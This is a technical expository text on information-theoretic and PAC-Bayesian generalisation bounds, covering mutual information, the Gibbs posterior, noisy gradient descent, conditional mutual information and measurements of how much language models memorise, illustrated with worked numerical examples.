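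Catoni stated the full identity in the introduction to *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, where he named the mutual information and pointed out that the average posterior is usually no better known than D. His remedy, localisation, starts from a prior that favours models with low true error. Nobody can compute that prior either, but Catoni showed how to bound the posterior's divergence from it using the training data. Alquier reads this prior as an approximation to the oracle prior. Dziugaite and colleagues show that the expected KL divergence can instead fall to a conditional mutual information when the prior is built from part of the training data.

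### From information to the average gap

Mutual information entered the study of generalisation a second time through a problem in statistics. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) considered analysts who compute many statistics on one data set and then decide which to report. In one of their examples, an analyst measures the activity of 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates most strongly with weight change. The correlation will tend to be weaker in a new group, because the gene ranked first partly by chance.

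Russo and Zou proved that the average bias of the reported number is at most σ sqrt(2I), where σ measures the noise in each statistic and I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the computed values. If the analyst chooses the statistic before seeing the data, I is zero and so is the bias. If the analyst reports the largest of m independent statistics that are pure Gaussian noise, I is ln m. For m = 1,000, the bound is 3.7σ, and the true average of the largest value is about 3.2σ. Reporting one of the ten largest at random lowers I to ln 100 and the bound to 3.0σ.

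A learner that picks a model by its training error is in the same position as the analyst, and the bias of the reported number is the generalisation gap. Russo and Zou's theorem covered a finite list of candidates. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended it to any set of models and stated it in terms of the whole training set. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound is

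| E[ L_D(W) − L_S(W) ] | ≤ sqrt( I(W;S) / (2n) ),

where the average is over both the training set and the weights.

The proof uses nearly the same steps as the PAC-Bayes proof. Both start from Hoeffding's lemma for one fixed weight vector. The PAC-Bayes proof then averages over weights drawn from the prior P, whereas Xu and Raginsky's averages over weights drawn from Q̄ independently of S:

E_S E_{w~Q̄}[ exp( λ(L_D(w) − L_S(w)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ).

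Xu and Raginsky need only an average, so they skip the Markov step and its ln(1/δ) term. Both proofs then use the Donsker-Varadhan formula. The PAC-Bayes proof applies it to the distribution of the weights, once the training set is given. Xu and Raginsky apply it to pairs of weights and training sets, comparing weights paired with their own training set to weights paired with an unrelated one. The KL divergence between these two distributions of pairs is the mutual information by definition, so

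λ E[ L_D(W) − L_S(W) ] ≤ I(W;S) + λ²/(8n).

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = sqrt(8n I(W;S)) gives the bound, and negative values of λ give the same bound in the other direction. The mutual information, unlike the observed KL divergence, is fixed for a given algorithm and data distribution, so λ can be set to its best value without loosening the bound.

Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, derive both kinds of bound from a single inequality that Tong Zhang published in 2006. For losses between 0 and 1 it implies

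E_S[ exp( λ(L_D(Q_S) − L_S(Q_S)) − KL(Q_S||P) − λ²/(8n) ) ] ≤ 1.

Markov's inequality turns this into a PAC-Bayes bound. Moving the average inside the exponential instead bounds the average gap in terms of the expected KL divergence. With the oracle prior, this becomes Xu and Raginsky's bound.

Researchers took a while to notice how close the two literatures were. Xu and Raginsky used the identity, which information theorists call the golden formula, to look for an algorithm that minimises training error plus a multiple of I(W;S). Because I(W;S) depends on the unknown D, they replaced it with the larger quantity E_S[KL(Q_S||P)], and the solution was the Gibbs posterior, which Catoni had already studied at length. Alquier remarks that Xu and Raginsky seem not to have known of PAC-Bayes bounds, and he quotes later work by Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou that credits Catoni with the link between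 the best prior and the mutual information. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) applies the same step, optimising a PAC-Bayes bound over the prior, to the accuracy of statistical estimators.

### A thousand Gaussian means

A simple example shows how much the prior can matter. The data are n = 1,000 vectors with 1,000 coordinates each, and every coordinate is an independent Gaussian draw with variance 1 around an unknown mean. The "weights" are the average of these vectors plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.01 in each coordinate, so the posterior for a given training set is a Gaussian centred on the sample average with variance 0.01 in each coordinate.

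The sample average varies from one training set to another, with variance 1/1,000 = 0.001 in each coordinate. So the oracle prior is a Gaussian centred on the true mean with variance 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. The mutual information follows from the standard formula for a Gaussian signal in Gaussian noise:

I(W;S) = (1,000/2) ln( 1 + 0.001/0.01 ) = 500 ln 1.1 = 47.7 nats.

Next, take a prior centred on the true mean but with variance 1. This is already a generous assumption, since in practice nobody knows the true mean. The expected KL divergence is

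E_S[ KL(Q_S||P) ] = 500 ( 0.011 − 1 − ln 0.01 ) = 1,808 nats.

The difference, about 1,760 nats, is the divergence of the oracle prior from this wider one. For any loss between 0 and 1, sqrt(x/2n) bounds the average gap at 15.4 percentage points when x is 47.7, and at an almost useless 95.1 points when x is 1,808. Both calculations use the same algorithm, the same data and a prior with the same centre.

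The table gives the expected KL divergence and the resulting limit for other priors, including priors whose centre is off by 0.1 in every coordinate.

| Prior variance | KL, centre correct | Limit on gap | KL, centre off by 0.1 | Limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 95.1 points | 1,813 | 95.2 points |
| 0.1 | 706 | 59.4 points | 756 | 61.5 points |
| 0.02 | 122 | 24.7 points | 372 | 43.1 points |
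| 0.011 | 48 | 15.4 points | 502 | 50.1 points |

A narrow prior works well only if its centre is almost exactly right. With the centre off by 0.1, the prior with variance 0.02 gives a lower expected KL divergence than the one with variance 0.011, and no choice of variance brings it below 371 nats. With the wide prior, moving the centre makes almost no difference. A large KL term for a neural network may therefore come mostly from a poor prior, so we can't conclude from the 5,000 nats in the previous section's worked example that the weights hold that much information about the training data.

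### The weights as a message

The KL divergence also has a meaning in terms of communication. Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which model to use, and they agreed on a code beforehand. The code corresponds to a prior in which, as Alquier notes, a model with an L-bit codeword has probability of about 2^−L. A model with prior probability P(w) therefore takes about log2(1/P(w)) bits to send.

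If many models are about equally good, the sender can reduce the net number of bits needed to send one. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used this idea, now called the bits-back argument, in 1993 to train neural networks with noisy weights. The receiver already has the training inputs and wants the labels. The sender transmits a model w drawn at random from the posterior Q_S, then the corrections that turn the model's predictions into the true labels. Drawing w uses about log2(1/Q_S(w)) random bits. Once the receiver has the labels, they can run the same training procedure, work out Q_S and recover those random bits. The bits could have carried another message, so they don't count towards the length of the model's description. The net length is log2(Q_S(w)/P(w)) bits, and its average over draws of w is the KL divergence in bits.

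In the earlier case, a thousand models out of a million are equally good. Naming one of the million takes about 20 bits. Choosing at random among the thousand uses about 10 random bits, which the receiver recovers, so the net message length is about 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. For continuous weights, the number of bits needed to name w grows without limit as the precision increases, but the number of bits recovered grows at the same rate, and the difference converges to the KL divergence.

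The identity compares two codes. The best possible code is built on the oracle prior, and its average length is the mutual information. A code built on any other prior P is longer by KL(Q̄||P) on average. In the Gaussian example, the average length is 69 bits with the best code and about 2,600 with the wide prior. Most of those 2,600 bits specify that every coordinate lies within a few tenths of the true mean. This holds for nearly every training set, so those bits give the receiver almost no information about which one the sender had.

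The coding interpretation gives the KL term a concrete meaning, but Hellström and colleagues caution against reading too much into the mutual information in a generalisation bound. In Claude Shannon's theory of noisy channels, mutual information determines the highest rate of reliable communication. It appears in a generalisation bound because the proof uses the Donsker-Varadhan formula to move from one distribution to another. Other formulas give valid bounds that replace mutual information with other measures of dependence.

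### An average over an unknown distribution

In the Gaussian example the mutual information has a simple formula, but computing it still requires the variance of the data. For a neural network, estimating the mutual information directly would mean training on many fresh data sets and comparing distributions over a very large number of weights. In practice, people choose a prior P and compute KL(Q_S||P), which on average overestimates the mutual information by an unknown amount.

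The mutual information also describes an algorithm, not a particular trained model. Suppose one algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the weight vector w₀. Its mutual information is zero. Another algorithm searches a large set of models for the best fit and happens to find w₀ on today's training set. Its mutual information may be large, even though the two trained models are identical and have the same true error. We therefore can't compute I(W;S) from the trained weights alone, because it depends on what the algorithm would have done with every other training set.

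Xu and Raginsky's bound limits the average gap, and the same mutual information gives a much weaker guarantee for most training sets. For losses between 0 and 1, they proved that the gap exceeds α with probability at most β if n is at least (2/α²)(I/β + ln(2/β)). In the Gaussian example with β = 0.05, dividing by β turns 47.7 nats into 953, and the limit on the gap rises from 15.4 points to more than 100. The guarantee is weaker because an average of 47.7 nats could come from an algorithm that extracts 953 nats from one training set in twenty and nothing from the rest.

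For this algorithm, the square-root PAC-Bayes bound is much tighter than Xu and Raginsky's if we use the oracle prior. The KL divergence on a given training set is then close to 48 nats, with a standard deviation of about 2. The bound is therefore about 16.6 points at 95% confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound applies to the average over weights drawn from the posterior, while Xu and Raginsky's applies to a single draw, but most of the improvement comes from using the divergence for the actual training set.

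### When the information is infinite

The noise in the Gaussian example is essential. If its variance is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the mutual information is 347 nats and the limit on the average gap is 41.6 points. At a variance of 0.0001 they are 1,199 nats and 77.4 points, and at 0.00001 the limit exceeds 100 points. Without noise, the mutual information is infinite.

The mutual information between the weights and the training data is infinite whenever an algorithm is deterministic and its weights vary continuously with continuous data. Each posterior is then a single point, so its KL divergence from a smooth distribution such as the average posterior Q̄ is infinite. The expected KL divergence is never smaller than the mutual information, so no prior can make it finite.

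The bound becomes useless here even though the weights still generalise well. If we measure the loss by squared distance, Hellström and colleagues give the exact average gap as 2/n per coordinate for data of variance 1. This adds up to 2 over the thousand coordinates, compared with a true error of about 1,000. Squared distance has no upper limit, so the bound above doesn't apply to it directly, but the comparison is still informative. The gap is exactly 2 at every noise level, including zero, because the added noise is independent of the data. As the noise shrinks, the extra information is in ever finer decimal places of the weights, which have almost no effect on the loss.

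Storing the weights with finite precision makes the information finite, but not necessarily small. Xu and Raginsky show that if the weights can take only M values, the mutual information is at most ln M. The union bound contains the same quantity, which was about 10.4 million nats for the 470,000-weight network in the first section. If a deterministic algorithm gives different weights for each possible training set, someone who knew the algorithm could in principle work out the whole training set from the weights.

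*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) instead measures the information that the weights hold about one example at a time. Even when the whole training set determines the weights, a single example usually doesn't, so the information about that example stays finite. For losses between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the average gap by the average of sqrt(I(W;Z_i)/2) over the training examples Z_i. In the Gaussian example without noise, each example contributes half a nat and the limit is 50 points, whereas the original bound is infinite. With noise of variance 0.01, the limit is 15.1 points, only slightly below the original bound's 15.4.

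Adding noise doesn't always give both a small error and small mutual information. Suppose a classifier on the number line answers "yes" above some threshold, and some threshold is always right. A learner can set the threshold at the smallest training example labelled "yes". It then misclassifies a new example only if that example is a "yes" and lies below all the training ones, which has probability at most 1/(n + 1) for n training examples. With 1,000 examples the true error averages less than 0.1%, but the mutual information between the threshold and the training data is infinite if the numbers come from a continuous distribution. Hellström and colleagues describe a 2017 proof by Livni and Moran that every algorithm for this problem, noisy or not, has a large error or large mutual information on some data distribution. The result also covers the KL term in PAC-Bayes bounds. The conditional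 mutual information (CMI) of Steinke and Zakynthinou avoids this problem because it measures only information about which of two given examples was in the training set, so each training example contributes at most one bit.

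## How much information particular training algorithms leave in the weights

For most training algorithms, nobody can compute the mutual information between weights and data. A few algorithms use randomness simple enough to give an exact formula or an upper bound. The best understood of these comes directly from the PAC-Bayes bound.

### The posterior that minimises the linear bound

For a fixed λ, the linear bound on the true error is L_S(Q) + (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n), and only the training error and the KL divergence depend on the posterior Q. The **Gibbs posterior** multiplies the prior probability of each weight vector by an exponential of its training error:

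G_S(w) = P(w) exp(−λL_S(w)) / Z, where Z = E_{w~P}[ exp(−λL_S(w)) ].

This is the distribution G from the proof of the Donsker-Varadhan formula, with h(w) = −λL_S(w). For any posterior Q, the identity used there becomes

λL_S(Q) + KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||G_S) − ln Z.

The right side is smallest when Q is the Gibbs posterior, where it equals −ln Z. So the lowest certificate the linear bound can give is (ln(1/Z) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

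The Gibbs posterior equals the prior at λ = 0 and concentrates on the model with the lowest training error as λ grows. In the first section's example, with an even prior and training errors of 10% and 20%, λ = 22 gives the posterior of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B.

### The link to the marginal likelihood

*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) applies this result to the log loss, −ln p(y|x,w), where p(y|x,w) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With λ = n, the factor exp(−nL_S(w)) is the product of those probabilities over the training set, or likelihood, so the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Z becomes the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. Bayesian statisticians use the marginal likelihood to choose between models. Minimising the bound over priors and posteriors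 therefore amounts to choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood.

Suppose a share p of the prior's probability falls on models that predict every training label with certainty, and all other models give those labels almost no probability. Then Z is about p, and the minimum is about ln(1/p). A more flexible model family may contain models that fit better, but if its prior spreads probability more thinly, p falls and the minimum rises.

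The match requires λ = n, which is a poor setting for the linear bound. The term λ/(8n) is then 1/8 for any n, so for losses between 0 and 1 the bound exceeds the training error by at least 12.5 percentage points. With λ = √n the term shrinks to zero as n grows, but 60,000 examples then count for only as much as about 245 would in the Bayesian posterior. The log loss also has no upper limit, so Germain and colleagues either restrict the prior to models whose loss stays in a fixed range or assume that very large losses are rare enough.

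The marginal likelihood and a PAC-Bayes bound can also select different models. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that they penalise the same KL divergence differently. Per example, the penalty is KL/n in the marginal likelihood and roughly the square root of KL/(2n) in McAllester's bound. When the KL divergence is below n/8, an extra nat increases the square-root penalty more, so McAllester's bound favours models that stay closer to their priors.

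### An exact formula for the average gap

Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, found an exact formula for the average generalisation gap of the Gibbs posterior. The derivation starts from its logarithm:

ln G_S(w) = ln P(w) − λL_S(w) − ln Z.

We average this over weights paired with their own training set, then over weights paired with an unrelated one, and take the difference. The prior term depends only on the weights and Z only on the training set, so their averages are the same in both cases and cancel. This leaves λ times the difference in average loss. The weights were not trained on the unrelated set, so it serves as fresh data, and the difference in average loss is the average generalisation gap.

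The same subtraction can be written with information measures. Let J(W;S) be the mutual information with its two distributions swapped, that is, the KL divergence of the product of the separate distributions from the joint one. Its name is lautum information, which is "mutual" spelled backwards. The difference between the two averages of ln G_S(w) is I(W;S) + J(W;S), so

average gap = ( I(W;S) + J(W;S) ) / λ.

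The Gaussian example from the previous section, with 1,000 vectors of 1,000 coordinates, can be used to check the formula. With squared distance as the loss, a prior with variance 1 in each coordinate and λ = 49.5, the Gibbs posterior is a Gaussian with variance 0.01 in each coordinate, centred very close to the sample average. The mutual information is 46.7 nats and the lautum information is 51.3 nats, so the formula gives a gap of 98.0/49.5 = 1.98. As λ grows, the gap tends to 2, which is the gap for the plain sample average.

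For losses between 0 and 1, the formula also limits the information itself. J is never negative, so the gap is at least I/λ, while Xu and Raginsky's bound puts it at no more than sqrt(I/(2n)). Both can hold only if

I(W;S) ≤ λ²/(2n), and therefore average gap ≤ λ/(2n).

Neither limit contains the number of weights. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026) restates a common view that I(W;S) grows linearly with the number of parameters and so makes the bound vacuous for deep networks. I(W;S) does grow linearly in the Gaussian example, where every coordinate adds the same amount of information, but not for a Gibbs posterior with a bounded loss and a fixed λ, however large the network.

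With a small λ, the algorithm may not fit the data. Suppose n = 60,000 and the prior puts a share e^−5000 of its mass on models with 3% training error and nearly all the rest on models that guess at random between two classes. The good models outweigh the bad ones only when 0.47λ exceeds 5,000, so λ = 11,000 is enough. The KL divergence from the prior is then about 5,000 nats, but the mutual information is at most 1,008 nats and the average gap at most 9.2 points. At least about 4,000 of the 5,000 nats therefore reflect a poor prior, not information about the particular training set. If the good models were much rarer, λ would have to be larger, and the limit on the gap grows with λ, reaching 50 points at λ = n.

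### Effective dimension

How much of the prior falls on good models depends on the geometry of the loss. The excess loss R(w) is the expected loss of w minus the lowest expected loss that any weights achieve. If a model has one weight, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and R(w) = w², the share of the prior with excess loss below ε is √ε. With d weights that each affect the loss in this way, the share is proportional to ε^(d/2). Narrowing the prior down to models within about 1/n of the best therefore takes about (d/2) ln n nats of information. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models, uses the same penalty.

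In a neural network, many weights stop affecting the loss near the best solutions. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with an excess loss of (x² + y²)z². A tiny linear network has this loss if two inputs pass through weights x and y to one hidden unit, then through a weight z to the output, and the right output is always zero. When z is zero, the excess loss is zero whatever x and y are. If z is uniform between −1 and 1 and the pair (x, y) is uniform on a disc of radius 1, the share of the prior with excess loss below ε is 2√ε − ε. For ε = 0.0001 that is about 2%, compared with about one in a million if all three weights affected the loss near the best solution.

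The exponent in this example is 1/2 instead of 3/2. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, calls it the **real log canonical threshold**. We write it as κ here. The formal definition uses the function

ζ(s) = ∫ R(w)^s P(w) dw,

extended to negative s. κ is minus the largest s at which this function becomes infinite. In the example, ζ(s) = 1/((2s + 1)(s + 1)), which is infinite at s = −1/2 and s = −1, so κ = 1/2. It never exceeds d/2, and it doesn't change if we describe the same model with different coordinates.

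Wang and Yang prove that κ can replace the parameter count in a bound for the Gibbs posterior with λ = ωn, where ω is a sufficiently small constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior's average excess loss is at most

(A/n) ( κ ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀ ),

where A and C₀ do not depend on n. (A further term, which can only lower the bound, appears when several directions tie for the smallest exponent.) Apart from the logarithm, this shrinks like 1/n and not 1/√n. The proof requires the fluctuations in a model's excess loss to be small whenever the excess loss itself is small. Squared loss meets this condition if predictions are bounded and the noise rarely takes extreme values, and so does logistic loss under stronger assumptions.

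One application is filling in the missing entries of a matrix that is the product of two thin matrices. If the full matrix has 1,000 rows, 20 columns and a true rank of 2, and the learner allows a rank of 10, the two factors have 10,200 parameters. κ is then 1,090, compared with 5,100 for half the parameter count. For networks with rectified linear units, κ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the true function, however large the trained network is.

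These results help explain why extra weights need not hurt, but they don't provide certificates. κ depends on the unknown true function, and the network result assumes that some smaller network represents that function exactly. In the matrix case, Wang and Yang bound the constant C₀ by a quantity that grows like the square of the allowed rank times the number of rows and columns. For the example above, this bound is far larger than κ ln n at any realistic sample size. The theorem also covers only exact samples from the Gibbs posterior, which nobody can draw for a large network.

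### Gradient descent with added noise

Langevin dynamics offers a way to approximate those samples. **Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics** (SGLD) is ordinary training by gradient descent on small random batches, with Gaussian noise added to every weight at every step:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η g_t + ρ ξ_t.

Here η is the learning rate, g_t is the gradient of the loss on the current batch, ξ_t is a vector of independent Gaussian draws with variance 1, and ρ sets the size of the noise. If ρ² = 2η/λ and the steps are small, the distribution of the weights moves, under suitable conditions, towards the Gibbs posterior for λ.

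*Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018) bounds the information that the final weights hold about the training data S by adding up the contribution of each step. The final weights are part of the path W_1, …, W_T, so they can't hold more information about S than the path does. By the chain rule for mutual information, the path's information about S is the sum over steps of the information W_t adds given the earlier weights.

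To limit one step's contribution, compare it with a step that has the same noise but no gradient. Given W_{t−1} and the batch, both results are Gaussians with variance ρ², and their centres are η|g_t| apart. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2ρ². The comparison step works as a prior that ignores the data, and the expected KL divergence from any such prior is at least the mutual information. If no gradient is longer than L, then

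I(W_T;S) ≤ η²L²/(2ρ²) added over all T steps.

Pensia and colleagues use the capacity of a Gaussian channel for this step, which gives the slightly smaller (d/2) ln(1 + η²L²/(dρ²)). Their argument holds for any way of choosing batches that doesn't use the current weights.

The sum is large at realistic settings. With n = 60,000, batches of 100, ten passes through the data, a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients clipped to length 1, training takes 6,000 steps, and setting ρ² = 2η/λ makes the sum 15λ nats. At λ = n that is 900,000 nats, and Xu and Raginsky's bound on the average gap is 274 points. Reducing the bound to 10 points requires λ = 80. In the 470,000-weight digit network from the first section, each step's noise would then move the weights by a distance of about 11 and the gradient would move them by at most 0.01, so the network could not learn anything useful.

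Pensia and colleagues also consider a case where the learning rate falls as 1/t and the noise variance equals the learning rate. With L = 1 and ten passes over 60,000 examples, one at a time, their formula limits the information to about 7 nats and the gap to 0.8 points. But the gap is small because the algorithm barely uses the data. This much noise corresponds to a Gibbs posterior with λ = 2, under which the odds of a model with no training errors against one that gets everything wrong are only e², or 7.4, times their prior odds.

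The chain-rule limit can also be far above the true information. If training used a loss between 0 and 1 and ran until it reached the Gibbs posterior with λ = 80, the weights would hold at most 0.05 nats of information about the data, against 1,200 nats in the calculation above. The sum counts all the information about the data in the whole training path, including information that later noise erases, so it can only grow as training goes on.

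### Replacing the worst gradient with a forecast

For deep networks trained without clipping, the maximum gradient length L is enormous or even infinite. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) removed L from the bound by comparing each step with a prediction based on training data, rather than with a step that has no gradient. Their best-performing version sets aside one random training example and predicts every step from the other n − 1. If the batch doesn't contain that example, the prediction is exact and the step adds nothing to the bound. If it does, the amount added depends on how far that example's gradient is from the average gradient of the others, divided by the batch size. They call this difference the incoherence of the gradients.

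They measured both quantities on several data sets and architectures, and found that the squared incoherence was between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared length of the gradient. A reduction of that size would shrink the 900,000 nats above to between 90 and 9,000, and the 274-point limit to between 2.7 and 27 points. Their bound also stayed non-vacuous for many more epochs than an earlier one based on gradient lengths. However, it was tightest with small learning rates and heavy noise, and they acknowledge that these settings make a very low training error hard to reach.

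*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* had made a smaller improvement in a different way. Its per-example bound adds a term for an example only at the training steps whose batch includes it, which tightens Pensia and colleagues' bound by a factor of about the square root of ln n.

### Ordinary gradient descent and its noisy copy

Most practitioners train without added noise, so the argument above doesn't apply to them. Much of the later work listed in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) aims to extend it to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding noise only in the proof.

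They take the weights W_1, …, W_T that SGD produces and define a noisy copy alongside them. The copy makes the same gradient steps, computed at the original weights, but adds Gaussian noise with variance σ_t² at step t. At the end it equals W_T plus Gaussian noise, so its information about the data is finite and the chain rule can limit it. The gap for SGD then differs from the copy's gap only by the effect of the noise on the loss. For losses between 0 and 1,

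|average gap| ≤ sqrt( (1/n) Σ_t (η_t²/σ_t²) E[ V_t + Γ_t ] ) + |E[Δ]|.

V_t is the gradient variance, the squared distance between the batch gradient and the gradient of the true expected loss. Γ_t is the gradient sensitivity, which is how much the gradient of the true expected loss changes when the noise moves the weights. Δ is how much noise at the final weights changes the loss on new data, minus how much it changes the loss on the training data. It is small when the loss is flat around the final weights.

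Because the noise exists only in the proof, the bound holds for every sequence of noise levels, and we can use whichever gives the lowest bound. More noise reduces the contribution of V_t but raises Γ_t and usually Δ. The noise levels and learning rates still can't depend on the data.

The resulting guarantees are weak. With small batches and one pass through the data, Neu and colleagues get a bound that shrinks like n^(−1/3), but only with a learning rate of order 1/n. At a rate of exactly 1/n, n steps together can move the weights no farther than the length of the longest gradient. With batches of about √n examples, the bound shrinks like 1/√n. It improves as batches grow, whereas in practice training with large batches often generalises worse. Neu and colleagues note this mismatch and add that their analysis doesn't explain why SGD reaches solutions that generalise. *On the Generalization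 of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) later removed the gradient sensitivity term from the bound, leaving terms for the spread of the gradients and the flatness of the final solution.

### Counting the bits that language models store

All of these limits are upper bounds, and they could be very loose. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much trained models store. They trained small language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on random text, with each token drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it.

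A language model that gives a sequence probability p can compress it to about log2(1/p) bits. Morris and colleagues subtracted this compressed length from the known information content of the data and counted the difference as memorised. They trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on data sets of increasing size, for a million steps each with five random seeds. The total number of memorised bits rose with the size of the data set, then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

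Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the storage raised capacity by less than a tenth. The largest model in this comparison, with 6.9 million parameters, stored 25 million bits, about as much information as 36,000 of the random sequences contain. These figures are lower bounds on capacity because gradient descent may not find the best way to store data. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it can store at most about 0.002 bits per token.

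On real text, a model can also lower its loss by learning how language works. To separate this from memorisation, Morris and colleagues counted as memorised only the bits that a model saves beyond those saved by a larger reference model trained on much more text. Memorisation by this measure rose until the data filled the model's capacity, at around 100,000 sequences, and then fell as the model began to generalise. With the largest data sets, a model given the first 32 tokens of a training sequence completed it correctly about as often as it completed unseen text.

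These measurements are closely related to I(W;S). Morris and colleagues define "unintended memorization" for random variables as the mutual information between the weights and the data once the data distribution is known. Their measurements, however, concern one model and one data set instead of an average over training sets. They count only what can be recovered from the model's own predictions, although someone who knew the training algorithm might recover more from the weights. For random text, the compressed length is on average at least as long as the best possible code given the weights, so the measured bits underestimate I(W;S) on average. For real text, the result also depends on the reference model. If that model falls short of the true distribution, some general knowledge of language counts as memorisation.

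A trained model may hold much less information than its capacity, which is a maximum over all kinds of data. A 470,000-weight network filled to 3.6 bits per weight would hold 1.2 million nats. With 60,000 training examples, Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap between training and test error would then be above 300 percentage points. But a network that memorises 60,000 random yes-or-no labels needs to hold only 60,000 bits about them. If it held only that much about its training set, the bound would be 59 points, compared with an actual gap of 50.

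## What the weights reveal about which examples were used

The mutual information between weights and training data can be infinite even for a learner that generalises well. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, proposed a narrower measure of how much the weights reveal about which half of a known list of examples the learner trained on.

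### Pairs and coin flips

The supersample is a list of 2n examples drawn independently from D and arranged in n pairs. A fair coin flip for each pair determines which example the learner trains on. The training set is therefore n independent draws from D, as usual. The other n examples, called ghost examples, are used only in the analysis.

Let U be the list of coin flips. The **conditional mutual information** (CMI) is the mutual information between the weights W and the flips U for known pairs, averaged over the pairs:

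CMI = I(W; U | pairs).

Suppose there is a single pair (a, b), and the learner outputs model A with probability 0.9 after training on a, and model B with probability 0.9 after training on b. This is the same as the earlier learner with two possible training sets, so the information is again 0.37 nats.

The n fair coin flips carry n bits of information, or n ln 2 nats, so CMI is at most n ln 2, which is 41,589 nats for n = 60,000. This limit also holds for deterministic training, where the ordinary mutual information is usually infinite, but such training often reaches it. If every selection of examples leads to slightly different weights, someone with the pairs and unlimited computing time could train on all 2^n selections and find the one that reproduces the weights, which would reveal all the flips.

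### From the flips to the gap

The proof follows Xu and Raginsky's, with the flips in place of the training set. With the pairs and a weight vector w fixed, we flip a fresh set of coins independently of w. In each pair, we subtract the loss on the picked example from the loss on the other. The fresh coin decides only the sign of the difference, so the difference averages zero. It lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as that of a single loss, so Hoeffding's lemma gives a bound of exp(λ²/(2n)) for the mean over pairs, where the earlier proofs had exp(λ²/(8n)).

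The Donsker-Varadhan formula then compares weights paired with their own flips to weights paired with fresh ones, and the KL divergence between the two cases is the mutual information. With the weights' own flips, the picked examples are the training data and the others are new data, so the mean difference is on average the generalisation gap. This gives

λ × (average gap) ≤ CMI + λ²/(2n),

and the best λ yields

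|average gap| ≤ sqrt( 2 CMI / n ).

When the conditional mutual information (CMI) is at its maximum of n ln 2 nats, the bound is 1.18, which is vacuous. The bound falls below 1 when CMI is under n/2 nats, or about 0.72 bits per training example.

CMI is never larger than I(W;S), but its bound has a worse constant, so it is tighter than Xu and Raginsky's only if CMI is less than a quarter of I(W;S). The example with 1,000 Gaussian vectors of 1,000 coordinates does not meet this condition. With noise of variance 0.01, I(W;S) is 47.7 nats. Knowing the pairs removes about half of the uncertainty about the sample average, so CMI is at most 500 ln 1.05, or 24.4 nats. This limits the gap to 22.1 points, compared with 15.4 from the ordinary mutual information. Without noise, I(W;S) is infinite and CMI is 693 nats, its maximum, so neither bound is useful.

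CMI is an average, so it gives little information about rare failures. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe an algorithm that completely overfits with a small probability p and otherwise outputs a fixed model. Its CMI is about pn, so a CMI bound can't guarantee a failure probability below CMI/n.

### Learners with small CMI

Some algorithms look at all the training data but build their output from only k of the examples. One is the support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it. Once we fix the pairs, the output depends on the flips only through which k of the 2n examples the learner keeps. There are at most (2n)^k ways to choose them, and a quantity with N possible values carries at most ln N nats. So

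CMI ≤ k ln(2n).

With k = 100 and n = 60,000 this is 1,170 nats, and the limit on the average gap is 19.7 points. Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove that the average true error is at most twice the average training error plus 3 CMI/n, which is useful when the training error is small. If the learner fits its training data perfectly, the average true error is at most 5.8%.

For the threshold classifier that places its cut-off at the smallest training example labelled "yes", the k ln(2n) formula gives 7.6 nats at n = 1,000, but a direct calculation gives at most 1.39 nats (two bits) for any n and any data distribution. The smallest "yes" example in the supersample is in the training set with probability 1/2, and the cut-off is then there. Otherwise the cut-off is at the second smallest with probability 1/2, and so on. (If two of these examples come from the same pair, the search ends sooner.)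 The entropy of the cut-off's position is therefore at most two bits. At n = 1,000 the resulting bound on the true error is 0.4%, while the true error is below 0.1%.

A small model class doesn't guarantee low CMI. Any threshold between the largest "no" example and the smallest "yes" example fits the data, so a learner could choose one whose last digits encode the whole training set. That learner's CMI would be close to the maximum, although thresholds have VC dimension 1. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore prove only that for every class of VC dimension d, some algorithm minimises the training error with CMI at most d ln n + 2. They conjecture that the ln n factor is unnecessary if the algorithm's training error may be slightly above the minimum.

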